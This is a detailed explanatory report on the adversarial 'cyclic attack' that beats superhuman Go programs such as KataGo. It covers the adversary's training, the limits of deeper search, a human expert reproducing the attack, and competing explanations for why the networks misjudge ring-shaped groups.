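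KataGo was also slightly weaker in these tests than it could have been with the same number of visits. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split the search among 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, using more threads usually makes a program play a little worse. Ten million visits is still an extreme setting. It can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it is 125 times the number ELF OpenGo used to beat professionals.

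The adversary both wins and loses by large margins. The project's page of sample games, *Cyclic attack*, includes ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board while it prepares the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

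The attack also needs a large enough board. In tests on smaller boards against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

Playing strangely is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs that, for example, played random moves around the edge of the board, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. Only the mirroring program won any games against the patched KataGo, and it won very rarely, even when KataGo played without search.

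### The adversary is a weak player

Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the paper's two lead authors, played the finished adversary twice. He won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to the *Human games* page on the project's website.

Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on the KGS Go Server, a public site, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Pelrine, who analysed the game above, is 6 dan. GNU Go, an old program without a neural network, ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the same server, so it is stronger than the adversary, even though KataGo would easily beat it.

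The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary because its search predicts the opponent's moves with KataGo's policy head, so against people it planned for replies they were unlikely to make. An adversary with a better model of human players might have done better. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they doubt it would have won many more games, because the adversary's strategy transfers poorly even to other networks from KataGo's own training. Better predictions would help only if people could be led into the same mistakes as KataGo, and even a novice could evidently anticipate the ring.

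### How the strategy developed

The ring was not the adversary's first successful method. To trace the adversary's development, the team's Go expert studied games from about ten points in its training. At each point he looked at five games against each of four opponents: a very early KataGo network, a stronger one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. All four had the pass-alive defence. Whenever the adversary won, it was by a capture that its opponent had misjudged, and never simply because KataGo played too cautiously.

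At first, the adversary won consistently only against the very early network. The expert found no strategy that a person could describe. The captures mostly came soon after the victim's last chance to avoid them. KataGo's early networks therefore seem to have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position when they play without search.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating the two stronger networks when they played without search, and its games followed a clear pattern. The adversary let the victim build a huge group with few liberties, then surrounded it with ko fights and single stones in atari. The victim often lost the group by filling one of its last two liberties to connect two parts of it. The group was sometimes a ring, but more often it wasn't. Tseng and colleagues later used the first version of the adversary that could beat Latest without search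 as a starting point for new attacks, and they also describe that version as non-cyclic.

This method was weak against search because the victim could save the group until the last moment, and even a moderate search would find the saving move. Against Latest with 4,096 visits, the adversary won almost no games.

The adversary also started losing more often to the very early network, which should have been the easiest opponent. The expert attributes this to the network's habit of defending heavily when it is far ahead, even where no defence is needed. The adversary had left many stones in atari, and by capturing them the network often saved its large group by accident. Human beginners do something similar when they can't tell whether a group is in danger. If this is right, the early network's better results at this stage don't mean that it evaluated the positions more accurately than the later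 networks did.

From around 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It did very well against opponents without search but struggled against those with search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert suggests that its traps were too short. It was still leaving many stones in atari, as in the earlier method, so the opponent's last chance to escape often came only a move or two before the capture. The successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits all seemed to need a gap of at least three moves. Towards the end of training, the gaps got longer and the adversary began to win consistently against deeper search.

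A relatively small amount of training, about 450 GPU-days, raised the adversary's win rate against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits from 64.6 to 94 per cent.

### How much does more search help?

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation and never make a mistake. The practical question is how well a feasible amount of search protects it from the attack.

The adversary's falling win rates in the table suggest that deeper search helps KataGo somewhat, but they don't show that it helps KataGo judge rings more accurately. As KataGo's search deepens, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo becomes less like the opponents that the adversary trained against. KataGo might also lose less often just because it happens to build fewer rings.

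Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo directly on positions from ten games in which the patched version, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the earlier adversary, the one from the 77 per cent result. In each game, the team's expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing positions where good and bad moves were fairly easy to tell apart. They then gave KataGo more visits and checked which move it ranked first. They did the same with six other games, in which the last chance to escape had come only three moves before the capture.

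| Visits | Correct (of 10) | Inconclusive (of 10) | Wrong (of 10) | Correct, three-move traps (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move is usually a strong threat that the opponent has to answer, which postpones the decision without changing the result. More search clearly helps, but not with every increase. In one of the ten positions, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

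The results for the three-move traps are more surprising, because an intermediate player can read three moves ahead without much trouble. KataGo got only two of the six positions right at 100,000 visits. It still got one wrong at 500,000 and at one million, and found the right move there only at 2.5 million.

A short trap can take a lot of search to find because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with each move. In a position with 100 legal moves, there are about a million possible sequences of three moves, and about 10^16 of eight. KataGo relies on its network to narrow the search, which doesn't help much if the policy head favours the wrong moves and the value head rates the resulting positions as won.

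Go players discussing the January 2023 version in a forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, provided a little informal evidence for this. One of them ran KataGo on a position from one of the adversary's games, after switching off the setting that widens the search for human users. After 10,000 visits, every legal move had at least 50. This would make sense if KataGo rated almost every move as winning, since small differences in value would then do little to concentrate the search. However, this was only one position, and the score was extremely lopsided.

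The adversary can set longer traps when KataGo searches more deeply. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that the earlier adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the finished adversary had won against KataGo with ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary could capture the ring, including any delaying moves KataGo played. The average rose from 6.36 to 8.36 moves (p = 0.014). Six games in the first set had a gap of only three moves, while no gap in the second set was shorter than five.

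Wang and colleagues infer that the additional training taught the adversary to hide its captures better. But the comparison includes only games that the adversary won, and at ten million visits KataGo probably escapes from the shorter traps. They acknowledge this bias but say that it can't be large, because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games. It could be larger than they suggest. Removing the shortest quarter or so of the first set (six games) would raise that set's average to 7.4, so in the extreme case the bias alone could account for roughly half of the difference. The expert's impression that the later positions were also more complicated supports the inference, but complexity is harder to measure.

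The most extreme test used five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with one million visits per move. Wang and colleagues again went back to KataGo's last chance to win in each game, this time allowing it one billion visits, about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions. Five is a small sample, and the positions were bound to be hard because KataGo had already failed in them with a million visits. But such positions are not rare in games against this adversary, which beats KataGo at a million visits about four times out of five.

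KataGo's wins also somewhat overstate how much search helps it. In each of ten games that the earlier adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo had built a ring or come within one stone of building one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let it escape, in at least some cases because its search predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that any player with a big lead might make to finish the game safely, so those moves don't show that it had recognised the danger.

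The same thing happened at a million visits. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games, 5 of them after reaching a winning position and then making a mistake. Wang and colleagues returned to these five positions and used the recursive version of the adversary's search, which simulates KataGo's search as well as its policy. Simulating 10 visits for KataGo was enough to correct the mistake in two positions, and 100 visits corrected a third. The remaining two took 10,000 and 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 82. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than KataGo's million.

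Wang and colleagues conclude that search substantially improves robustness and is worth using, but can't solve the problem without a revolution in hardware. The evidence supports this best for a fixed adversary: with a few hundred thousand visits, KataGo usually escapes traps designed for a version of it that searches little. An attacker who can train against the deeper search regains much of the lost win rate. Most of the attacker's extra computation happens once, in training, while KataGo has to search more deeply on every move of every game. At ten million visits, KataGo searched about 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary and still lost most of its games.

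## Can people use the attack, and does it work on other programs?

Kellin Pelrine was the Go expert who learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and won with it unaided. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot on the KGS server that ran a customised version of KataGo and had no connection with the researchers. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. A sample that small is compatible with a true win rate as low as 68 per cent, but even the best professionals almost never beat a program this strong.

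Pelrine also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A player puts handicap stones on the board before the game starts, normally to make up for being weaker. With nine, a top human player would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine.

He then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong self-play program, at 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, the KataGo network was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament and should be at least as strong as Latest. So the attack did not depend on quirks of the exact network the adversary had trained against. Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts these two wins took. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, which gives a better idea of his success rate against that program.

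### The recipe

Pelrine's games all follow roughly the same plan:

1. Build a group of stones that will end up inside the ring.
2. Let the program surround that group, or lure it into doing so, until its own stones form a closed loop.
3. Surround the loop from the outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout, the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

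In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White. By move 36 he had set up the inner group in the upper right part of the board. By move 95 he had arranged the surrounding stones so that Black's best move was to complete the ring. KataGo's mistake came later, when it neglected the ring. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, but still had to capture it before KataGo defended. By move 210 none of Black's stones in the area could escape, and KataGo resigned.

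The game against Leela Zero was riskier. After move 95, Pelrine tried to enclose the ring instead of playing a safe connecting move. He had enclosed it by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the groups around it. It failed to, lost the ring and resigned at move 199.

In the nine-stone game, the bot's handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the group slightly harder to set up. At move 141 his encirclement was complete but full of defects, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

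Pelrine lost only one of the 15 games without a handicap. He captured the ring in that game, but the bot had enough territory elsewhere to win. A player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* also lost to KataGo even though it let him kill a large group.

### How good a player do you have to be?

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023. The extract that the American Go Association published describes Pelrine as "one level below the top amateur ranking". Other outlets shortened this description. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* gives his rank in the text, but the headline suggests that any amateur could do it.

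Pelrine is a very strong amateur, which in Go means only that he isn't a professional. The researchers describe him as 6 dan, and Barchilon, reporting on a Colorado tournament for the American Go Association's journal, lists him at the same rank and as the winner of all four of his games in the top section. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, overstates his strength by ranking him second among American amateurs, probably after misreading the Financial Times's phrase.

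Some of the coverage was also unclear about what the computer contributed. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* explains below its headline that Pelrine had no computer help during the games. The flaw was also already known to some people, although the Financial Times described it as unknown. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on another Go forum, Wu wrote that the misjudgement of cyclic groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. The new discovery was that an opponent could create such groups deliberately and win with them.

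The simpler reading also fits the researchers' own summaries. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to replicate. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, goes a little further and says you can teach the strategy to a human who can then beat these programs unaided. Both statements are true of Pelrine. According to Mezha.Media, he told the Financial Times that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

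There is much less evidence about weaker players. One forum user posted a win over a KataGo bot in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, but the bot searched only 50 playouts (roughly the same as visits) per move, so it probably wasn't superhuman. A contributor to *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions that a 5-kyu player, ten ranks below Pelrine, succeeded, probably in the same game. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a newsletter item, reports that the novice who beat the adversary could not beat KataGo with the adversary's strategy, but the item seems to describe the first version of the study, in which the adversary won by the passing trick.

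A person needs to be good at Go to use the attack, even though the adversary itself plays at about 17 kyu. The adversary can look up KataGo's likely replies, whereas a person has to foresee them from experience, count the liberties of several large groups and keep the score close enough for the capture to matter. Pelrine's skill probably made up for not having those predictions. The idea is easy to explain to a beginner, but winning with it against KataGo at full strength is much harder, and a 6-dan player's results don't show how much weaker a player could be and still win.

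### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested their finished adversary on two programs it had never trained against. Neither program could resign, and both searched deeply enough to win most games against Latest at 128 visits.

| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3–12% |
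| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1–8% |

These rates are remarkable for a player this weak, though they are far below 97 per cent. On the Elo scale, someone who wins 3.5 per cent of games is about 576 points below the opponent. The earlier estimates put this version of ELF at around 4395, so the adversary did about as well against it as a player rated 3820 would be expected to, and that rating is close to the best human's. Even a true win rate of 1 per cent would imply a rating of roughly 3600. A 17-kyu player can't get such results by playing good Go, and the adversary got them by capturing rings, as it does against KataGo.

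The adversary did so much worse than against KataGo partly because its search still predicted every reply with KataGo's network, as it did in its games against people. Different programs may also need to be attacked with different moves. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF and, he thinks, MiniGo on cyclic positions, and that all of them made the same misjudgement as KataGo. But he expected the moves that lead each program into trouble to vary with its style of play.

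Pelrine could adjust to that because he knew what he was trying to build and could respond to whatever Leela Zero played. He was also far better than the adversary on the rest of the board. His six wins in nine games aren't directly comparable with the adversary's 6.1 per cent win rate, because Leela Zero had about a tenth as much search in his games. But he also beat it at 100,000 visits, more than it used in any game against the adversary. Training a new adversary against Leela Zero would be a fairer test of how exploitable the program is, but Wang and colleagues tried only the one trained against KataGo.

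Pelrine also had less access to his opponents than the adversary had to KataGo. He couldn't query their networks and had no large collection of their games. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop a method against an open-source system and use it on a closed one. The attacker would still need an open system with the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues list cases in which people independently replicated the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A later page on the project's website, *Vision transformer*, also lists Golaxy, another Chinese program, as vulnerable. The case against Golaxy is weaker because the early evidence consisted of test positions that it misjudged, and an opponent may not be able to force such positions in a real game. Go players also wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that people were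 using the method on the Fox server and against the bots on the AI-Sensei website. These second-hand remarks don't give the bots' settings, so they show that the method spread but not how well it worked.

### Copying the later attacks

By 2024 KataGo had been training on cyclic positions for more than a year, and Tseng and colleagues had trained new adversaries to beat the updated networks. Pelrine, a co-author of their study, also tried to copy these attacks, again without a computer's help during play. Two of the three, which the study calls "continuous" and "big", are new forms of the cyclic attack. In the third, the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason.

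| Attack | Opponent | Visits | Pelrine's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won; several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic | Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four |

The last opponent was a program that Tseng and colleagues built around a different type of neural network. Pelrine beat it at the same setting at which it had won two of three games against professionals, so he would have had little hope of winning by ordinary means. He concentrated on giving his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the program could only save its ring by defending it early.

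The continuous attack was the hardest of the cyclic attacks. Pelrine could build the right shapes, including a distinctive pattern of cuts inside the ring, but KataGo kept defending in time. His successful game, from May 2024, needed an extra deception. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes it move by move. KataGo's ring had a valuable tail of stones. At move 277 Pelrine threatened to cut off the tail with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo played elsewhere, and he captured the tail. KataGo could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the inner group, which would have left it well ahead. It played elsewhere again, Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring was lost.

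Tseng and colleagues suggest that this worked because capturing the tail was a natural move in its own right, so KataGo's search was less likely to follow up the threat to the ring. They found that KataGo with 4,096 visits makes the same mistake at the critical point. The computer adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so Pelrine didn't simply copy its method. Either the adversary exploits a subtler weakness or Pelrine missed part of its strategy.

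The big attack went much faster. In July 2024 Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the same KataGo network running with eight times as much search. The difficulty was mostly in making the inner group large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other groups. He again aimed for many liberties on the surrounding groups. This fits Wu's February 2023 prediction, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that attackers could probably still exploit the retrained KataGo by settling the ring's fate long before they captured it.

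According to the project's page, the big attack is easier for people to learn than the continuous one, and probably easier to carry out. That may be right, but Pelrine tried the big attack after more than 20 games of practice against the same network, so the comparison favours it. Both wins were against the December 2023 network, not the newer one that the big adversary had been trained to beat, so they don't show how a person would do against later networks.

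With the gift attack, Pelrine could set up the right shapes but couldn't get KataGo to play the losing move once it searched properly. For the attack to work, KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the losing move, but not enough to find the reply that punishes it. If there are more valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there aren't, it searches the local position more deeply and avoids the mistake. The computer adversary can apparently keep the search within this range at 512 visits, though its win rate drops sharply above 1,024. In the cyclic attacks, a person can make up for deeper search by moving the decisive moment further ahead of the capture. That isn't possible in the gift attack, because KataGo only has to look ahead a small, fixed number of moves.

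## Why does KataGo misjudge cyclic groups?

KataGo's game simulator handles captures exactly, so the mistake must start with the network, whose estimates guide the search until a capture is close enough for the search to find. Researchers have looked for the cause in how the network counts liberties, its convolutional design and its self-play training, and more than one of these explanations could be right.

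### Counting the same liberties twice

The best-known explanation comes from David Wu, KataGo's creator. He set it out most fully in the comments on the 2023 blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

In each convolutional layer, a point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it. Wu compares this to the game of telephone. To work out how many liberties a long group has, the network has to pass partial counts along the stones, layer by layer. One stone might receive a count of three from the east, add a liberty of its own and pass a count of four to the west, while other counts travel eastwards in the same way. (KataGo's global pooling doesn't solve this, because averages and maxima over the whole board don't show which stones belong together.)

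Passing a liberty count from stone to stone works for any group whose branches all end. If the group forms a large loop, the count can travel back to where it started, and the network adds the same liberties again.

A toy model, far simpler than anything in KataGo, illustrates the problem. It has four stones with one liberty each. In every round, each stone sends each neighbour a number: its own liberty count plus the number its other neighbour sent it in the previous round. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberty count plus the latest numbers from its neighbours.

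| Round | End of a line | Middle of a line | Any stone in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 21 |

On the line, every stone's estimate reaches the true total of 4 and stays there, because the end stones have nothing new to pass on. In the ring, the number from each neighbour grows by one every round, so the estimate after t rounds is 1 + 2t and keeps growing. The same formula holds for longer rings with one liberty per stone. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the count would stop after a fixed number of rounds. For a ring of 30 stones, 40 rounds would give a count of 81 instead of 30.

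The correct count is the number of distinct empty points next to the group. Wu's alternative is a running sum with a local correction for points that touch the group from more than one side, like the point in the crook of an L. The two give practically the same answer unless the group contains a large loop, and the running sum is easier to compute because it doesn't need extra memory to track which points it has already included. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places it has visited.

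KataGo should have no trouble with small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, because a few network layers are enough to span the whole shape and such loops occur constantly in training.

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, gives a slightly different explanation. In his version, the network follows the group in every direction and adds up eyes as well as liberties, so it could also count one eye several times.

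Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the loop in many of them while keeping the inner stones surrounded, which is possible because stones that touch only diagonally are not connected, for either side. The misjudgement consistently disappeared. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or inside, next to the inner group. The blog post's author had doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since those problems contain no large loop.

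These tests are good evidence that the loop matters, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples are the main reason for the misjudgement, but he described the counting procedure as a hypothesis without explicit evidence.

Miscounted liberties alone don't explain the error. KataGo's inputs mark stones that have exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct number as the adversary fills the ring's last liberties. Yet its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99 per cent until a move before the capture. Miscounted eyes might explain why the network gives the correct number so little weight, because a group with two eyes is safe even with only two liberties. But Tseng and colleagues describe a later adversary that, unlike the original,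 gets its victim to build a ring with an eye. For miscounted eyes to explain the original attack, the network would have to be treating the space around the inner stones as an eye.

KataGo also misjudges some rings that are missing a stone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably treats these as closed. That would make sense if it passes counts across gaps that an opponent can't cut through, since good players also consider the stones on either side of such a gap connected. But the relevant loop would then be defined more loosely than the one in the toy model.

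### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison and also examined the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on. They prepared pairs of positions in which only one board had a complete ring. The boards in a pair differed only in the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or in the placement of a single stone.

The researchers built the first pair of boards by hand to keep it simple. They based the second on a game that one of them played against KataGo, and the third on one of the adversary's games. In each pair, the change left the best move and the safety of every group the same and altered the score by at most one point. In the first two pairs the ring was already dead, but many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is probably the best evidence that the loop itself causes the error, and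 it doesn't depend on interpreting the activations.

Wang and colleagues first ran nine networks from KataGo's training, without search, on the ring position from the second pair and compared their activations. Latest was in the middle of the series, and the last two networks had trained on cyclic positions. The activations hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the newest network gradually diverged from Latest, and the gap became pronounced around layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22.

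Each layer outputs 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. When Wang and colleagues averaged over whole channels, both retrained networks separated from the other networks after layer 21. In layer 26, two or three channels differed between Latest and the newest network across the entire board.

They then compared the activations of Latest alone on the two boards of each pair. The same channels stood out in the position from the real game and in the hand-built one. The difference was fainter in the third pair, where the ring was alive and KataGo was winning. The channels showed nothing unusual in a fourth pair, where neither board had a complete ring and moving the stone didn't matter.

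So these channels respond to whether the ring is closed, and training on cyclic positions changes them in a similar way to breaking the ring. This is a correlation, and showing that the channels cause the misjudgement would require changing their values and checking whether the network's judgement improves. Wang and colleagues suggest trying such interventions on these channels, but caution that the root cause may lie elsewhere, since the networks begin to diverge in earlier layers.

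The channels might reflect the network's estimate of who is winning rather than the loop. Breaking the ring changes that estimate sharply in the first two pairs, so any signal that tracks it would change too. Such a signal could easily appear across the whole board, and its sign could depend on whose turn it is, as the sign of these activations does. The third pair is some evidence against this explanation, because KataGo is winning on both boards, but it also shows the weakest difference.

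The double-counting hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that some quantity in the network builds up from layer to layer as information travels round the ring, until it exceeds the true count. Researchers would have to find that quantity and show that correcting it also corrects KataGo's judgement.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, poses the open problem of finding a mechanism for counting liberties that explains why the cyclic attack works. It suggests starting with eyes, because an eye is either there or not and the network only has to count to two. Liberties are harder to study because the opponent in a fight sometimes needs an extra move before she can safely fill one, so the effective number of liberties can differ from the number on the board.

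### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo use convolutional networks, and the closed Chinese programs probably do too. If passing information between neighbouring points causes the problem, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it. Wu wrote in 2023 that he had no idea whether it would, and that nobody he knew had tried.

Tseng and colleagues tried a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. Their network divides the board, padded from 19 by 19 to 20 by 20, into 100 patches of two by two points. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch take information from any other patch, so one side of a ring can take information from the opposite side in a single layer.

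The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method, but replaced the part of the network in between with a transformer. The final network had 16 layers and 29 million parameters, compared with about 47 million in Latest. To save computation, they began with a 4-layer network, moved to 8 layers and then 16, and started each larger network on games the smaller ones had played. All of these games came from the transformers' own self-play, so the program can't have picked up the weakness by imitating KataGo. The training took 563 GPU-days.

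A small convolutional network, trained as a control with the same settings for 121 GPU-days, ended up about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters. Transformers therefore seem less suited to Go, at least at this scale.

The 16-layer transformer needs a lot of search to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits per move, which is level with the best human players and, in their view, just short of superhuman. *Vision transformer* describes its three games against professionals, which it played with 65,536 visits. The model beat Yilun Yang (7-dan) by 12 points, lost to Ryan Li (4-dan), and then won the rematch by 4.

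The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer is well below its top strength at that setting, but a player of about 17 kyu should still have no chance against it. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, gradually raising the transformer's search to 2,048 visits. The new adversary won 78 per cent of its games even when the transformer had 65,536 visits.

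The new attack still relies on a ring, but it tends to use small inner groups on very crowded boards. In one game, the transformer completed the ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255. This capture would normally have made the ring safe, but the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 nothing could save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

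Including the original adversary's training, this attack used more than four times as much computation as training the transformer did. The result therefore shows that a transformer has the same kind of weakness as KataGo, but not that exploiting it takes as little computation relative to the target's training.

Further tests suggest that the two types of network fail for the same reason. The adversary trained against the transformer also does very well against the convolutional control, so it isn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and more so as they got stronger. The control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which may mean transformers are slightly more robust.

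*Vision transformer* concludes that the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. The experiment does show that a program without a convolutional network can have the weakness, but convolutions could still make it worse. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might avoid the weakness. They also cite *ResTNet* (2024), in which T.-L. Wu, T.-R. Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers. That program did better than a similar-sized convolutional one on a set of cyclic positions but was still vulnerable.

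The experiment weakens the double-counting hypothesis but doesn't rule it out. Wu expected the error because each convolutional layer uses information only from neighbouring points, which isn't true of a transformer. Attention gives a patch direct access to information about a distant stone, but the network may still have to follow the connections step by step to determine whether that stone belongs to the same group, and it could learn the same faulty running sum. Tseng and colleagues studied how the transformer plays and evaluates positions, not its internal calculations, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it miscounts in the same way.

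### What self-play leaves out

The transformer and convolutional programs were both trained through self-play. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely remaining cause, although they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

Wu estimates that fewer than one in a thousand normal games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. Latest probably still encountered such rings in training, since it trained on 56.6 million games, and even if only one in 10,000 had such a ring, that would be more than 5,000 games. But judging them correctly would have reduced the network's average error very little.

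Many of the natural examples would also have misled KataGo, because large rings are often alive. A group normally can't live on false eyes, which look like eyes but let the opponent capture some of the surrounding stones separately. In a ring, those stones may connect the long way round, so that two false eyes are enough. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. A network that overrates rings will judge many of these groups correctly by accident.

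Self-play can reinforce the mistake. If the network rates a vulnerable ring as safe, the attacker's search is unlikely to pursue it, because the attacker uses the same network as the defender. The ring survives, its owner wins, and KataGo stores one more position in which a ring turned out to be safe. Random noise in the search can occasionally produce an odd move, but surrounding a ring takes dozens of coordinated moves. This argument is an inference from how the training works, not from a count of what happened to the rings in KataGo's games.

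KataGo's misjudgment of cyclic groups may seem to contradict the theory that self-play leads to unexploitable play. Wang and colleagues trace that theory to George Brown's 1951 work on fictitious play, a procedure in which each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has chosen rock too often will face paper, which makes scissors more attractive, and the long-run averages approach one third for each move.

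KataGo's training differs from this procedure in two ways. Its search improves on the network's moves but doesn't find the best reply to the network. A best reply to Latest would have exploited any large weakness it had, including the one with rings. KataGo also trains on a moving window of recent games rather than against an average of its entire past. For Latest, that window held about 68 million of the 2.9 billion training positions, or just over 2 per cent. The proof therefore doesn't apply to KataGo, and the attacks don't refute the proof.

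The attacks also do not necessarily refute Czarnecki and colleagues' argument about transitivity among strong players, because the adversary is weak. The argument could still hold for players who are all trying to play good Go, which are the only opponents KataGo faces in self-play. But it does not extend to opponents outside that group.

Self-play explains why programs with different networks share the weakness, and Wu found some support for the idea that cyclic positions are too rare in the training data. After KataGo started a small fraction of its training games from such positions, its evaluation of many of them changed dramatically within two months. But retrained networks still lose to new versions of the attack, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the weakness. A better test of self-play's role would keep the convolutional network and change the training method, for instance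 by training against a varied population of opponents.

Another commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a poorly suited network and self-play could both contribute to the problem. If a network couldn't represent rings in general, losing to rings in the top left corner would only train it to defend against them there. When the adversary switched to the top right, the network would learn to defend that corner and lose what it had learned about the first. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, so more training would produce only local fixes.

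### Older blind spots

Other known weaknesses of Go programs help to separate a lack of examples from a calculation that is hard to learn.

Programs misplay Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated opening pattern, mainly because they lack training examples. Some of its variations require unusual moves that a program is unlikely to find by itself, so Wu added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions, and it had the same weakness. Li played the flying dagger in his first game against it, gained a considerable advantage and won, then agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch. One game is weak evidence, but it fits the view that gaps in its training can make a program fail, whatever type of network it uses.

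The position that Michael Dennis devised before the project began shows a different kind of difficulty. Black has several unconnected columns of stones. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black only has to connect those two, and otherwise can connect any others. Once all the columns are joined, Black captures a large white group and wins. A person can see this easily, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the strategy is hard for KataGo because Black has to follow it for many moves without a mistake.

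Ladders are the most useful comparison, because programs misread them despite training on many examples. More data is evidently not enough when the answer depends on following a long chain across the board. Cyclic groups may be difficult for a similar reason, and their rarity adds to the problem.

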